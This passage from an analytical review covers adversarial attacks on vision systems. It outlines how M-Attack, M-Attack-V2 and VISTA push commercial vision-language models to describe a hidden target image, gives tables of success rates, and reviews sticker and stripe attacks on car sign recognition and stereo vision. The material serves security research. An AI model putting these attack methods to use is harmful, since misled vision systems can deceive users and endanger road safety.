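2. Take a similar crop from the target photograph.
3. Run both crops through three open CLIP models, which turn each crop into a list of numbers.
4. Adjust the altered photograph within the budget to bring the two lists closer together.

Earlier attacks compared whole images, and their perturbations were spread evenly over the picture with little recognisable detail. Cropping lets details of the target build up in the perturbation. Without cropping, most attacks on the commercial models failed.

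The researchers had the commercial model describe both the altered photograph and the target. A language model then scored how similar the two descriptions were, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. An older attack had a success rate of 2 per cent or less under the same rule, so the rule doesn't count many failed attacks as successes. The table gives M-Attack's success rates on 100 images.

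| L∞ budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

The success rates of over 90 per cent all come from the largest perturbation budget, four times the standard for ImageNet. The white-box attack that cut CLIP's accuracy to almost zero needed a budget of only 1/255, although any wrong label counted as a success.

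Li and colleagues also chose keywords for each target photograph by hand, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". At the largest budget, GPT-4o's description matched at least half of the keywords 54 per cent of the time and all of them 13 per cent of the time.

### The same attack on newer models

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers later tested attacks on models released in 2026. They found that M-Attack's gradients were unstable. Two crops could share most of their pixels and still give almost unrelated gradients. Their new version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradient over ten crops at each step and aims at both the target and a few similar pictures. All the rates below are for a budget of 16/255.

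| Model | M-Attack, 100 image pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 image pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 image pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 97% |

Success rates measured on 100 pairs are rough. Zhao and colleagues report 58, 72 and 76 per cent for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna in different experiments with the same budget. Adding two open models of other kinds to the substitute CLIP models raised the success rate on GPT-6 Astra from 60 to 73 per cent.

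Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. The original M-Attack's success rate fell from 98 per cent on GPT-5 to 40 per cent on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 29 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The researchers used a different model to judge the results for the newer systems, but that is unlikely to explain changes of more than 50 percentage points in opposite directions. The tests don't show whether the companies added defences or just changed the part of the model that processes images.

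A low success rate may also mean only that the attack is poorly suited to the target. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) measured a 9 per cent success rate for M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their own attack, VISTA, reached 64 per cent with the same budget and no queries to Claude. VISTA covers parts of the photograph with grey patches and asks an open model, Qwen3-VL, what the picture shows. It uses the answers to estimate which regions matter most, then concentrates its changes there.

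VISTA can also put those questions to the target model. This takes 121 queries, three for each of 40 patches and one for the uncovered picture. The success rate then rose from 93 to 97 per cent on GPT-5, from 81 to 85 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 64 to 70 on Claude. The test used 100 image pairs, so gains this small could be due to chance. Most of the useful information came from the open model, which an attacker can query without the target's owner knowing.

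Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tested smaller budgets, but those results need checking. Six of their figures for GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are identical to those Li and colleagues had published for a different attack on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### How close, and how visible?

All these rates depend heavily on the similarity score threshold for success, which is 0.3. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised the threshold for the version of VISTA that queries the target, its success rates changed as follows.

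| Similarity required | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

The lenient threshold of 0.3 is still reasonable. Three people who didn't know the scores judged 300 of the responses from the version without queries. By majority vote, they accepted 77.7 per cent as matching the target, compared with 79.3 per cent under the threshold. People evidently count a loose description of the target as a successful attack, which is fair if the picture shows something else.

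Changes made with a budget of 16/255 are harder to call invisible. Zhao and colleagues asked people to pick out the altered pictures from a mix of clean and altered ones. At 16/255, participants identified 42 per cent of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of the clean ones. At 8/255, they identified 27 per cent and wrongly flagged 7 per cent. The participants knew that some pictures had been altered, so an ordinary user might notice less.

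Simple image processing gives mixed protection. On GPT-4o, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded 97 per cent of the time after JPEG compression. Purification, which adds noise to the image and has an image generator remove it, cut the rate to 72 per cent at a light setting and 7 per cent at a heavy one. But the heavy setting comes close to redrawing the picture. The researchers also didn't adapt the attack to the purifier, so 7 per cent is a minimum.

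### From printed photographs to stop signs

An attacker working through a camera doesn't control the exact pixel values, because distance, angle, lighting and the camera itself change them. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone, and many still fooled an ImageNet classifier. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, averaged the gradient over many simulated viewpoints and lighting conditions, then 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" from most angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign in most frames of a video filmed from a moving car.

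In these experiments, researchers mostly had full access to the classifier. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, carried out with altered speed-limit signs and without access to the model. It did not establish how many other cars the same method would fool.

### Thirty tests on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks meant to hide traffic signs from the recognition systems in four recent cars from leading brands. They presented the work, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the NDSS security conference in 2025. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack. The team tried three published sticker attacks on each function, designing each attack on two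 substitute models.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Set-ups that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 |

The team ran each set-up three times, and only two worked, each in all three runs. Both fooled the same car's stop-sign function, but the car still recognised altered speed-limit signs. The attack with the best published record failed in every test, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car. The team had to rebuild all three attacks because nobody had released the code. On the original substitute models, two of the rebuilt attacks performed about as well as the published versions and the third did better, so the failures were probably not caused by poor copies.

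Wang and colleagues found one possible reason, which is that some cars store the signs they detect. They showed a sign for as little as one second, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there. Earlier researchers had usually measured the share of video frames in which the attack worked. But when a car stores each detection, a hiding attack fails if the car recognises the sign even once.

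Suppose a car stores any sign it recognises and has ten independent chances to recognise one. An attack that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time has only a 35 per cent probability of hiding it on all ten. Storage helps an attack that makes the car see a sign that isn't there. If that attack works only 10 per cent of the time, it has a 65 per cent probability of succeeding at least once in ten. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of earlier hiding attacks to allow for storage, some published rates of 50 to 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less, even with white-box access.

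However, storage can't explain all the results. The one car that didn't store detections resisted every attack, and the one that two attacks fooled did. The cars' recognition models must differ in other relevant ways. The test conditions may also have favoured the cars. They approached at 5 miles per hour from about 50 metres away, so the stickers had to keep working for over 20 seconds. A faster car would have had less time to recognise the sign.

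### Stripes that change the distance

An attack through a camera can be plainly visible. In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* described an attack that uses stripes to target stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras placed side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one, so the system has to find the same point in both images and measure the shift.

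Repeated patterns make that matching ambiguous. Suppose a stripe on a car 20 metres ahead shifts by 10 pixels, and the stripes repeat every 10 pixels. If the system matches the stripe with its neighbour, it may measure a shift of 20 pixels and place the car only 10 metres away. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system estimated that part of that vehicle was closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

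This attack would work even though anyone looking at the vehicle would see both the vehicle and the pattern. The team, led by Sara Rampazzi, found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The University of Florida gives no success rates, so the attack's reliability is unclear. Rampazzi also points out that ordinary objects such as fences can cause the same error without an attacker.

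### Would a real attacker bother?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found no convincing real situation in which attackers would need to keep their changes too small to see. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, which works whatever model the car uses. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) similarly argued that attackers want the easiest method that works. Those who targeted the commercial phishing detector relied on simple image edits.

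Carlini and colleagues' case for small budgets implies that these budgets can be useful for testing a model even if they don't describe real attackers. A cruder attacker could probably exploit any weakness such a test exposes. But a good score doesn't show that the model can withstand cruder attacks, since a model that resists every change of up to 8/255 may still fail when someone crops the picture or covers part of it.

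Another reply is that gradients have become easy to compute. M-Attack computes them on CLIP models that anyone can download, and Li and colleagues published their code. Zhao and colleagues found that M-Attack takes about 22 seconds per picture on a single consumer graphics card. An attacker can run the code without knowing what a gradient is. When a company builds its product on an open model, the attacker may even have the exact weights of the target. Easier access to gradients weakens Apruzzese's point about effort more than Gilmer's point about motive, because knocking over a sign is still easier than designing a sticker for it.

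The argument for gradient attacks is therefore stronger for uploaded pictures than for road signs. Someone who uploads a picture controls every pixel until the service resizes or compresses it, and can try again if the first attempt fails. The attacker has a reason to keep the change small only if people will also see the picture; otherwise, even a limit of 16/255 is unnecessary.

Researchers carried out all of these attacks on cars and commercial vision-language models, so the success rates can't show how often anyone attempts them for gain. The phishing pages are better evidence of what real attackers do, but they don't provide a success rate because the researchers looked only at samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. That would exclude any page that fooled it completely.
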